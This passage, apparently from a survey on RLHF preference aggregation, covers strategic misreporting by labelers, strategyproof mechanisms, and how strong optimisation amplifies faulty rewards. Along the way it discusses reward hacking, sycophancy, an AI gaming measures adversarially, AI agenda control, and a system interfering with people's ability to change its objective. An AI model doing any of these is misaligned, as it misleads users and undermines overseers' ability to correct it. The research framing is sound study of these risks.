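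In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose a way to filter out careless feedback. Companies can monitor the annotators they hire, but ordinary users may click at random. To detect this, the developer shows users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If careful people prefer the stronger model 70 percent of the time, a user who picks it only half the time is probably guessing, and the developer can drop that user's answers. This filter would miss someone who lies about one political subject and answers everything else carefully. It could also remove someone who honestly prefers the weaker model's style.

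There is good evidence that feedback is skewed and that people could manipulate it, but little evidence that organised groups have done so. The lack of confirmed cases isn't very reassuring, because a strategic answer looks the same as a sincere one.

### A lie that pays

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a labeler could profit from lying. One example uses MaxMin-RLHF, a training method that maximises the utility of the worst-off labeler. Each labeler's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, which we can again call detail and warmth. Response A has 0.5 units of each, and response B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth.

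| Labeler | Weights on detail and warmth | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, honest | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 1, lying | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

If both labelers are honest, the lowest utility is 0.5 for A and 0.375 for B, so training picks A. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike warmth, A's lowest reported utility falls to 0 and training picks B. Labeler 1's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while labeler 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

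The example assumes that the model always gives the same response. If it could mix the two, it would give B only four sevenths of the time after this lie. But labeler 1 could still get B every time by reporting weights of 0.5 and −0.5.

Maximin encourages this kind of lie because it favours whoever seems worst off. Maximising the average has the same weakness, since labeler 1's original lie would also switch the result from A to B if labeler 2 cared only about warmth.

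Kleine Buening and colleagues add that one liar can make the average almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the liar claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, and the resulting response is nearly worthless to everyone. However, the liar in this example can report a weight as large as everyone else's combined. Putting all labelers' weights on the same scale would rule out such a large lie, but not the smaller lies above.

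Strategyproof methods can produce much lower average utility than the best possible. Suppose each of 100 labelers has a different favourite response, which has utility 1 for that labeler and 0 for the others, and a compromise has utility 0.99 for everyone. Random dictatorship, which picks a random labeler's favourite, gives an average utility of only 0.01. Using Gibbard's theorems, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible average utility.

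### Taking the median of people's weights

They avoid this limit by restricting the problem, much as the median rule for school start times did. Their learner estimates each labeler's weights from that labeler's own comparisons and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it keeps a range of plausible weights for each labeler and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians those ranges allow.

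The guarantee requires that the model can adjust every feature independently. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative, so labelers in effect decide the direction of each feature by majority vote. A labeler who wants more warmth can't gain by exaggerating. If the median is positive, the model is already as warm as possible, and if it is negative, a larger positive weight from this labeler won't change the median's sign.

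If the learner knew everyone's reported weights exactly, honesty would be a dominant strategy. In practice, the learner must estimate the weights from comparisons, so honesty is only approximately the best strategy. In a small sample, a labeler's mild preference for warmth can look like a dislike, and the labeler could prevent this by exaggerating the preference. The most anyone can gain by lying is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeler, so quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves this limit. The limit also depends on how well each labeler's comparisons cover everything the model might do, because a lie could lead to behaviour that honest answers never would.

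The loss in average utility when labelers are honest is, roughly, at most of order

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}.$$

The first term is the loss from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as more labelers take part. The second comes from estimation errors and grows with the number of labelers. To keep it constant, a developer who doubles the number of labelers needs four times as many comparisons from each.

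The first term is too optimistic when preferences are skewed. The proof treats the median as an estimate of the mean, which works only if the two are equal in the population. Suppose 60 percent of people give warmth a weight of 0.1 and 40 percent give it −0.9. The median is 0.1, so the learner makes the model as warm as possible. But the mean is −0.3, so this is the worst choice for average utility, however many labelers there are. Accounting for the strength of these preferences would fix this, but it would also give people a reason to exaggerate.

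Lying can also pay if the model can't adjust each feature independently. Suppose the only options are responses A and B from above, and three labelers have the following weights:

| Labeler | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The medians are 0.8 and 0.45, so A wins by 0.625 to 0.6. Labeler 1 slightly prefers B and can make it win by reporting no interest in warmth, which lowers the median for warmth to 0.2 and A's score to 0.5. Chatbot features often conflict like this, since a more detailed answer is usually longer and a very helpful one may be riskier.

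### Menus that a person's own report cannot change

Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features. They set aside the problem of estimating the weights and ask which protocols are strategyproof when people report them directly. In their model, each query asks the AI system to choose between two responses. The system's *impact* is

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\Pr(\text{first response}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\alpha\right],$$

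where $\alpha$ lists the differences in features between the first and second responses, and the average is over queries. To find out how much a person gains compared with a system that tosses a coin, we multiply each of the person's weights by the matching entry of $\psi$ and add up the results.

Suppose that in half of the queries, the first response has one more unit of detail than the second and one less of warmth. In the other half, it has one more unit of both. If the system picks the first response 80 percent of the time in the first case and 60 percent in the second, its impact is 0.2 for detail and −0.1 for warmth. With a weight of 1, someone who cares only about detail gains 0.2, and someone who cares only about warmth loses 0.1. These two numbers are enough to work out the system's effect on anyone.

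Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a protocol is strategyproof exactly when it is equivalent to offering each person a menu of impacts and giving them their favourite. The menu may depend on other people's reports but not on the person's own, so lying can only get them a different item from the same menu. The median rule for school start times works this way. The other votes were 7:30, 8:00, 8:30 and 9:15, so the parent who wanted 9:00 had a menu running from 8:00 to 8:30, and voting honestly got them 8:30.

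People can't gain by lying about their preferences if the protocol votes on each query separately and extra support never hurts a response. The protocol uses each person's reported weights to work out which response they would choose, and counts that as their vote. A lie can't improve the result of any query for the liar, so it can't increase their total gain, which is the sum over all queries. Majority voting qualifies, and so does random dictatorship, provided that the developer fixes everyone's chance of selection before seeing the reports.

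This is a wider choice than Gibbard's theorem allows for a single decision with three or more alternatives. It is possible because each query has only two responses and the protocol can settle each query separately. The assumption of only two responses is a better fit for a system that decides which of two patients gets a kidney than for a chatbot that can write anything.

Both rules also ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose the first response benefits 10 percent of people by 2 units each and harms everyone else by 0.1. The average gain is 0.11, but majority voting never chooses the first response, and random dictatorship chooses it only 10 percent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship's relative loss can be arbitrarily large, although they didn't find this pattern in their own data.

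Ordinary RLHF is strategyproof under special conditions. If labelers always choose the response they prefer and the training queries resemble those in use, the fitted model has the same average effect as picking a random labeler for each query and following that labeler's choice.

This is compatible with the finding that RLHF applies the Borda rule, which people can manipulate, because the developer uses the scores differently in each case. Here the model chooses each response as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, so a slightly higher score makes a response only slightly more likely. If the developer instead trains the model always to give the highest-scoring response, a small lie that reverses the order of two scores can change the answer completely.

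### Charging groups for their influence

Payments can discourage lying while still taking account of how much people care. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city that share the cost. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. Training maximises the total reported value, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

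Sun and colleagues prove that without payments, a group can usually gain by lying, even though the company puts all the reward models on a common scale. Suppose two groups have one member each. Group 1 values response X at 1 and Y at 0.5, and group 2 values X at 0.5 and Y at 1. The reference policy gives each response half the time, and the optimisation strength β is 4. Group 1 can lie by reporting that it values Y at 0.

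| Group 1's report | How often the model gives X | Group 1's true value | Payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Lying | 88% | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The payments in the last two columns follow the VCG principle, so group 1 pays for the loss that its presence causes group 2, with the training penalty included. The lie raises group 1's value by 0.19 but its payment by 0.27. The payments also remove a group's incentive to overstate its size.

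To calculate the payments exactly, the company has to retrain the model without each group in turn, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company could use versions of the model saved during the main run, but then honesty is no longer guaranteed to be a group's best strategy. Or it could stop the extra runs early, which keeps that guarantee but may leave the company owing money to some groups. For common training penalties, any other payment rule that makes honesty the best strategy can change a group's payment only by an amount that doesn't depend on that group's own report.

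They tested the scheme on Llama-2 7B, an older language model. In one test, one group cared about harmlessness and the other about humour. Without the payments, each group could gain by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences with the other. The payments removed those gains, as the theorem implies they should, so the more informative finding is that such simple lies worked on a real model.

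The scheme assumes that a group's benefit is its value minus its payment, so a score of 1 must be worth the same amount of money to every member of every group. Hospitals that already share a bill might accept this. In a whole population, the scheme would have the same problems with wealth and collusion as any VCG payment. It also works only for objectives that add up people's values, so a developer couldn't use it with maximin or Nash welfare.

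### Bidding for each word

*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes an auction that runs while the text is being written. The auction is designed for advertisers who share an advertisement, such as an airline and a resort that both want to attract visitors to Hawaii. Each advertiser submits a single number as a bid and has a language model that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The auction averages these probabilities, weighted by the bids, then draws a token and repeats.

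The auction doesn't require a figure for how much a set of probabilities is worth to an advertiser. If an advertiser wants one of two tokens to have a probability of 60 percent, Dütting and colleagues assume that it prefers 70 percent to 80, but they make no assumption about whether it prefers 50 percent to 80. Their assumption is enough to ensure that a higher bid never moves the result further from what the advertiser wants.

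Suppose the airline's model gives "Fly" a probability of 80 percent, the resort's model gives it 20 percent, and the airline bids 3 while the resort bids 1. "Fly" then has a probability of 65 percent, compared with 20 percent if the airline had bid nothing. The airline pays only in the 45 percent of cases where its bid changes the word, and it pays the lowest bid that would have changed it. Its average payment is 0.38 per token.

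The auction assumes that the organiser knows each advertiser's true model. Dütting and colleagues think it implausible that advertisers could usefully misreport something so complicated, but a crude exaggeration works in this example. If the airline submits a model that gives "Fly" a probability of 100 percent and lowers its bid to 1.29, "Fly" still comes up 65 percent of the time, but the airline's average payment falls to 0.21.

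*Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) raises the practical objection that bidding on every token requires more communication than bidding on a finished text. For a public system, the larger problem is again wealth, since the highest bidder would have the most influence over what the model writes.

### When people choose the questions or work together

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each labeler receives a fixed set of comparisons and answers them all according to one set of weights, which may not be the labeler's true weights. Real users write their own prompts, and they can lie about one subject and be honest about the rest. The single user in *LLM Hypnosis* could do both, so the guarantee for the median learner doesn't cover that kind of attack.

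The assumption of known features is also demanding. Wojtowicz and colleagues say their guarantees hold exactly only if the developer keeps the model's internal representation of text fixed and trains a simple linear layer on top. Ordinary training changes the representation too. If the chosen features leave out something people care about, such as whether a medical answer is true, reporting honest weights may no longer be a person's best strategy.

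A strategyproof rule protects against a person lying alone, but groups can still gain by coordinating. In the earlier bus-stop example, voting on each stop separately is strategyproof, and all three stops lose. But if two families agree to vote for each other's stops, both stops win. Each of these families gains 3 from its own stop and loses 1 from the other, while the third family loses 2.

Some training methods assume that a certain share of the feedback is corrupt but make no assumption about why. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several. These methods can therefore handle coordinated lying, but only up to the share of bad data they were designed for. A developer who can't tell how many accounts belong to the same group doesn't know whether the data are within that limit.

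Developers could also train the aggregation rule itself to resist lying. An and Du describe how researchers do this for auctions. One program searches for the lie that would benefit a bidder most, and training adjusts the rule to reduce that benefit. If the search is too weak, the rule seems strategyproof in testing but fails against a better search. A rule that passes today's tests could therefore fail once people have more capable AI assistants to find lies that benefit them.

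## Why does strong optimisation make a faulty aggregation rule more harmful?

A flaw in an aggregation rule or a lie by one labeller may change the learned scores only slightly, but the resulting harm depends on how the developer uses those scores. Halpern and colleagues warn that when training optimises strongly for these scores, a small difference between the scores of two responses can shift a lot of probability, so an error that looks minor in the reward model can become serious in the policy. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reports a more general concern among AI safety researchers that bad objectives will do more harm if systems get better at pursuing objectives and people don't get better at specifying them.

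### A wrong rule or a wrong measurement

A developer can apply the wrong rule to accurate data. Suppose a school district knows exactly what every family would gain or lose from each timetable, and picks the one with the highest total net gain. If all the losses fall on one neighbourhood, and fairness should have ruled that out, the district needs a different rule, because a better survey won't help.

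A developer can also apply a good rule to a flawed measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that labelers who work under lasting stress may start to prefer different responses. Independent shifts in all directions average out over many labels, but if a whole workforce shifts the same way, more labels from it only give a more precise measure of the wrong thing. The effect of stress is still a hypothesis, and nobody has measured its size.

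Strong optimisation can magnify both faults, and it does so in several ways.

### Small gaps become near-certainties

RLHF maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty divided by the optimisation strength β. If we raise the probability of a response $y$ slightly, the objective changes at the rate

$$r(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right].$$

At the best policy, this rate is the same for every response. Otherwise, moving a little probability from a response with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the objective. So $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ equals $\beta r(y)$ plus a constant, which is why $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(\beta r(y))$. For two responses, this gives

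$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\big(\beta\,[r(y_1)-r(y_2)]\big).$$

Suppose 55 percent of people prefer the first of two responses, which produces a reward gap of 0.2, and the reference policy gives both responses equally often.

| Optimisation strength β | How often the policy gives the first response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.995% |

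The policy matches the split among people at β = 1, but at β = 50 the 45 percent minority gets the response it prefers only about once in 22,000 answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes this as raising the population's preferences to the 10th or 100th power.

Stronger optimisation also magnifies measurement errors. Suppose 49 percent of people prefer a response, but the developer measures 51 percent. At β = 1, this error raises the probability that the model gives that response from 49 to 51 percent. At β = 50, the same error raises the probability from 12 to 88 percent.

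*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can neglect some people's preferences even when optimisation is weak and the reward model is perfect. At β = 1, the policy matches people's preferences only if the reference policy gives both responses equally often. If the reference policy gives the first response nine times as often as the second, but 60 percent of people prefer the second, the trained policy still gives the first 86 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which one side's preferences have almost no effect, *preference collapse*.

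They looked for it in two older models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating two random responses to each prompt. The reference policy usually assigned one response a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model often scored them much closer together. They think response length may be the reason, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks as the text gets longer. If so, the experiment is weak evidence that minority views disappear, because a model may almost never produce one particular long answer yet often produce some long answer that expresses the same view.

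Stronger optimisation would overcome the reference policy's bias in the example above. At β = 10, the first response falls from 86 percent to 14. But a β that suits one prompt won't suit another with a different starting bias, and raising β for all prompts favours the majority on each of them.

### All or nothing

A similar problem arises when a system divides resources. Suppose it has 100 units to split between two projects, and 51 percent of people want only the first while 49 percent want only the second. If each unit is worth the same as the last, and the first project gets $x$ units, average utility is

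$$0.51\,x + 0.49\,(100-x).$$

Every unit moved to the first project raises this sum, so the best split is 100 to 0. If the developer mismeasured the shares and the true figures are 49 and 51, the best split is 0 to 100. The mistake lowers average utility only from 51 to 49, but this two-point error gives everything to 49% of the population and nothing to the other 51%, instead of the reverse.

The same measurement error does much less harm if each extra unit matters less than the one before. If people's utility is the square root of what their project receives, the best split is about 52 to 48. The error changes the split chosen to 48 to 52, which lowers average utility by less than a tenth of a percent.

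Now suppose the developer uses the linear sum although people's utilities are really square roots. The data are accurate and the rule is wrong. The loss depends on how far the system goes in following the rule:

| Split | True average utility | Loss compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 7.07 | 0.02% |
| 60 to 40 | 7.05 | 0.3% |
| 90 to 10 | 6.39 | 10% |
| 100 to 0 | 5.10 | 28% |

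A weak system that starts from an equal split and moves ten units does almost no harm, but a system that can fully carry out the rule destroys more than a quarter of the possible benefit.

### What the objective leaves out

The second project was at least included in the sum. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the system's objective leaves some of them out entirely. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another.

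"Consequences of Misaligned AI" first proves that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective has fallen to its minimum. If one hadn't, the system could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

They then give two conditions under which continued optimisation eventually takes the person's utility below any level we choose. The first is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction has an outcome that is either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, this happens for every incomplete objective that increases with the attributes it includes, whatever algorithm the system uses.

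Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only revenue and quality in the objective. True utility is the sum of all four values, and the squares of these values may add up to at most 100. Suppose none of the values can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True utility |
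|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective keeps rising as optimisation continues, but true utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level. The designers could not tell from the early improvement that the fall was coming.

The model includes only one person, but we can read each attribute as the resources of a different group. If the rule omits a group, perhaps because its members never answered the survey, a weak system may happen to leave that group's resources alone, but a strong one takes any it can use elsewhere.

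### Goodhart's law

These are examples of *Goodhart's law*, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote in its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975, about monetary policy. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded it and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified:

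- *Regressional*: the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the option with the highest score probably owes some of it to error. Someone who picks a basketball team by height alone will get some tall people who play badly.
- *Extremal*: the measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Teenagers may benefit from a later school start, but not from one at noon.
- *Causal*: the measure and the goal go together without one producing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be longer, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.
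- *Adversarial*: somebody games the measure. Labelers and companies can do this, and so could a sufficiently capable AI system.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish two forms of Goodhart's law. In the weak form, optimising a measure too hard stops helping the goal, while in the strong form it harms the goal. They prove that the strong form is more likely when the distribution of errors has a long tail, meaning that very large errors are more common.

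### A wider search

A rule that works in almost every case can still fail under a thorough search. Suppose a flaw in the reward model gives one response in 1,000 the highest score. If a developer generates ten responses and picks the one with the highest score, the chance of picking such a response is 1 percent. With 1,000 responses the chance is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is 99.995 percent.

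The flaw might be in the rule itself. A system that adds up utilities and can consider every possible use of its resources might find, or create, something close to Nozick's utility monster. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a model in which an agent that pursues a goal over a large enough space of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability.

A capable system may also choose which alternatives people compare, which can give it a lot of power over the outcome. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, shows that a sequence of majority votes can generally lead from almost any alternative to almost any other when the alternatives differ in more than one way, as budgets and timetables do. The final alternative can be worse for everybody than the first.

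Suppose three people share 90 units, and each cares only about their own share. Somebody else writes the proposals:

| Stage | A | B | C | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| After the first vote | 31 | 31 | 0 | A and B |
| After the second vote | 32 | 0 | 1 | A and C |
| After the third vote | 0 | 1 | 2 | B and C |

Each proposal wins by two votes to one. By the end, all three people are much worse off, and the proposer can keep the remaining 87 units.

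Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that this kind of control requires the agenda setter to know everyone's preferences. People have to vote for whichever option they like better, even if the difference is tiny, without thinking about later votes. There must also be no limit on the number of proposals or on how much they differ. If each person has an ideal point and prefers alternatives closer to it, moving the outcome away from the centre of opinion usually takes an impractically long agenda or wild swings between proposals.

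Some of these obstacles would be smaller for a capable AI, which might predict people's preferences well and could write thousands of proposals. Procedural limits would be harder for it to overcome. Feld and colleagues note that parliaments in the English-speaking world normally vote on the status quo last, so the final proposal has to beat it. In the example, everyone would vote to return to 30 units each.

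### Fewer chances to stop

In Boston, the district withdrew the new timetable before any child had to get up earlier. Courts, vetoes, slow execution and the power to repeal a law also limit the damage from bad decisions. These checks are not part of the aggregation rule, so they can disappear when a fast AI system takes over the work of a slow institution, even if the rule stays the same.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show why speed matters in a version of their model where people can regularly replace the objective or switch the system off. In the worst case, the system sacrifices a huge amount of something the objective omits for a tiny gain in something it includes, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. People do better if the system doesn't waste resources and they keep updating the objective to cover what currently matters most to them. Each step is then an improvement,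 as long as the system doesn't change the world too much between updates or interfere with people's ability to change the objective.

In the recommendation example, designers who review the system halfway see that true utility has risen to 20 and can stop optimising there. If the system runs from start to finish between two reviews, they see only a fall from 16 to 14.1.

Checks also have a drawback, because a veto can block a good change as easily as a bad one. Boston's withdrawal spared some families an early start, but it also kept the old, unequal hours in place.

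### Evidence from flattery

The best-studied example of this amplification in language models is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a theorem that applies to any measurable behaviour. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response agrees with the mistake and 0 if it corrects it. Then training changes the frequency of agreement by

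$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}.$$

This follows because training weights each response by $e^{\beta r}$, which makes the new frequency of agreement $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]$ divided by $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\beta r}]$. Subtracting the old frequency leaves the covariance of $g$ and $e^{\beta r}$ in the numerator. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than correcting ones.

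Suppose the reference policy agrees with a mistake 20 percent of the time, and agreeing responses all score 0.2 more than correcting ones. Training raises agreement to 23 percent at β = 1 and 65 percent at β = 10. If agreeing responses score 0.2 less instead, agreement falls to 3 percent at β = 10.

Shapira and colleagues also point out that stronger optimisation can reverse the effect of training on agreement. Suppose every correcting response scores 1, while 99 percent of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 1 percent score 2. The reward model favours correction on average, and weak optimisation (β = 1) cuts agreement from 20 percent to 9. But strong optimisation (β = 10) raises it to 98 percent, because most of the probability goes to the rare responses that score 2. A developer who tested only the weakly trained model would think the reward was safe.

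The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's wrong answer or unjustified doubt to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 correcting ones and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the model worse on prompts where the reward wrongly favoured agreement, because the model agreed more often. On the other prompts, where the reward was sound, the model agreed less often and so improved.

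This supports the predicted direction of the effect but is weaker evidence of its size, because the researchers didn't train a series of models with increasingly strong optimisation. The 30 to 40 percent figure also applies to prompts that contain a mistake, not to ordinary conversations.

Sycophancy can come from either kind of fault. If labelers reward agreement without noticing, the measure is flawed. If they really want agreement, the data are accurate, and the developer has to decide whether that preference should count.

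### Training again and again

Repeated rounds of weak optimisation can also add up to strong optimisation. Developers often train a model, collect comparisons of its responses and train it again. Suppose they keep the same reward but replace the reference policy with the latest model each time. Every round multiplies a response's probability by $\exp(\beta r)$ and rescales, so ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 10. If two responses start at 50 percent each and their rewards differ by 0.2, the favoured one rises to 55 percent after one round at β = 1, 88 percent after ten and 99.995 percent after fifty.

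*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses this process for Identity Preference Optimization, which uses responses' average win rates in place of fitted scores. If people's preferences form a clear order and the reference policy always follows the latest model, all the probability eventually goes to the top response. Anchoring the policy partly to a fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still become very concentrated.

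When majority preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. Each training round favours the response that beats the most common one, and that response then becomes the next to lose. Suppose three responses beat each other in a circle, each with 60 percent of the vote, and the latest model writes all the responses that people compare. With a fixed reference policy, the probabilities keep oscillating if β is above about 17. If the reference gives 90 percent of its weight to the latest model, a β of about 7.6 is enough. Which majority the final policy satisfies then depends on when the developer stops training.

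Chen and colleagues simulated the process, without retraining a language model, on sets of four responses from HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated answers. They found stronger oscillation in the cyclic sets and more collapse in the ordered ones as training became more aggressive. They built the preferences by picking a rating criterion at random for each pair, which can create cycles, so the simulations don't show how common cycles are among real users.

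### What limits the harm

Strong optimisation is valuable when the aggregation rule is sound. Suppose everyone prefers correct medical advice to wrong advice, the reward gap is 2, and the reference policy gives each half the time. At β = 1, the model still gives wrong advice 12 percent of the time. At β = 5, it does so about once in 22,000 answers. Weak optimisation is therefore not always the safer choice. But a system that already performs well has less to gain from further optimisation and more to lose if the rule has a hidden fault.

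The KL penalty also limits how much training can raise a response's probability. If all scores lie within a range of width 1, training can multiply that probability by at most $e^\beta$. A response that the reference policy gives once in a million times can therefore rise to at most about one in 6,700 at β = 5 and one in 45 at β = 10. Above a β of about 14, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer restricts how often the response appears.

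*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the protection from a KL penalty can fail completely if scores have no upper limit and very large errors are too common. Suppose one response in a trillion gets a mistaken score of a million. A policy that gives such responses once in 1,000 answers raises its average score by about 1,000, yet its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.02. The other 99.9 percent of its answers are no better than before. The study notes that training might not produce such a policy, and that bounded scores prevent the problem.

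Diminishing returns also help, as the 52-to-48 split showed, but they help only the people the rule counts and can make matters worse for those it leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are part of one set of conditions that guarantees unlimited harm. As the system produces more of what it counts, each further unit adds less real value, while the system keeps taking from what it ignores.

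### From chatbots to more powerful agents

Most of this evidence comes from formulas, simulations and fairly small language models. A chatbot usually stays close to a reference policy that learned from human writing, and a user can ignore a bad answer. An agent that allocates money or runs a transport system might have no reference policy like this, and people can't opt out of its decisions. The formulas for fine-tuning don't carry over directly to such an agent, but the all-or-nothing split and the harm to omitted interests could affect it more than a chatbot, because neither depends on a language model and both get worse as the system gains control over resources.

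It is also unclear whether more capable systems exploit faulty objectives more. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes findings that the gap between learned and true reward grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger, but training a model harder on the same reward is different from making it more capable. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one study in which more capable agents often reached higher measured reward but lower true reward, and another in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter model.

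*SpecBench* (2026) compares how well AI coding agents do on tests they can see and on hidden tests of the same software. Strong and weak models both passed nearly all the visible tests. The stronger models did better on the hidden tests, although even the best scored lower on these than on the visible ones. The stronger models seem to have been better at working out what the tests were meant to check.

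That ability could make a flawed measure less dangerous. But the models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and the patterns the paper found may not hold for models that can.

Better understanding also helps less with a faulty aggregation rule than with errors in the feedback. A capable system might work out that labelers reward flattery by mistake, but it can't settle in the same way whether a 45 percent minority should get its preferred answer 45 percent of the time or never, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about that.

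## Which designs protect minorities when a model is strongly optimised?

Outputs are *separable* if different people can have different versions, and *shared* if a single choice applies to everybody. A chatbot can avoid choosing between the 55 percent and the 45 percent by giving each side the answer it prefers, but a school district has to set one timetable for everyone. Many systems produce both kinds of output. A chatbot can adapt its tone to each user, but its rules about helping with weapons also affect people who never use it.

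### Answers that can differ from person to person

For separable outputs, the simplest protection is personalisation, where the developer learns a reward for each user or type of user and adapts the model to it. Strong optimisation then doesn't favour the majority, because one user's feedback is never weighed against another's. Group-conditioned learning, which mixes the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to, is a partial form of personalisation.

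Personalisation also removes a check on each user's mistakes. In a shared reward model, other people's labels can outweigh one user's taste for flattery, but a personal one has only that user's labels. If a user rewards agreement, stronger optimisation makes the model agree more reliably on any subject, from arithmetic to elections. Other people may also bear the consequences, for example if an assistant confirms a parent's false belief about vaccines and the parent's decision affects other children. A developer could let personal feedback change only the style of answers and use a shared model for facts, but people also disagree about which questions are factual.

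Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe a design that requires no information about who the user is or which group a labeler belongs to. It replaces the single reward model with a weighted set of reward models. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for any two responses to a prompt, the share of reward models that score the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it.

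A developer can train one policy for each reward model in a calibrated set and pick a policy at random for each conversation. Suppose 55 percent of people prefer the first of two responses, so 11 of 20 equally weighted reward models score it higher and 9 score the other higher. Even if every policy always gives its top-scoring response, the minority's answer appears 45 percent of the time. With a single reward model and β = 50, it appeared about once in 22,000 answers. If everyone prefers correct medical advice to wrong advice, all 20 reward models score the correct advice higher, so strong optimisation removes the wrong advice from every policy. The developer could also show users several answers and let them choose.

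Calibration can fail to protect a very small minority. Shapira and colleagues report that developers can prune extreme outliers from the set of reward models and keep it calibrated. This is useful against malicious feedback, but it could also remove a genuine minority. Removing models with 2 percent of the weight changes the result for any pair by at most about two percentage points, so the loss of a 2 percent minority could go almost unnoticed.

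Pairwise comparisons also don't determine people's favourites. If half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. A set calibrated to the second population's comparisons could therefore consist of the first population's rankings. None of those rankings puts B first, although B is the favourite of half the second population.

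### Outcomes that everyone has to share

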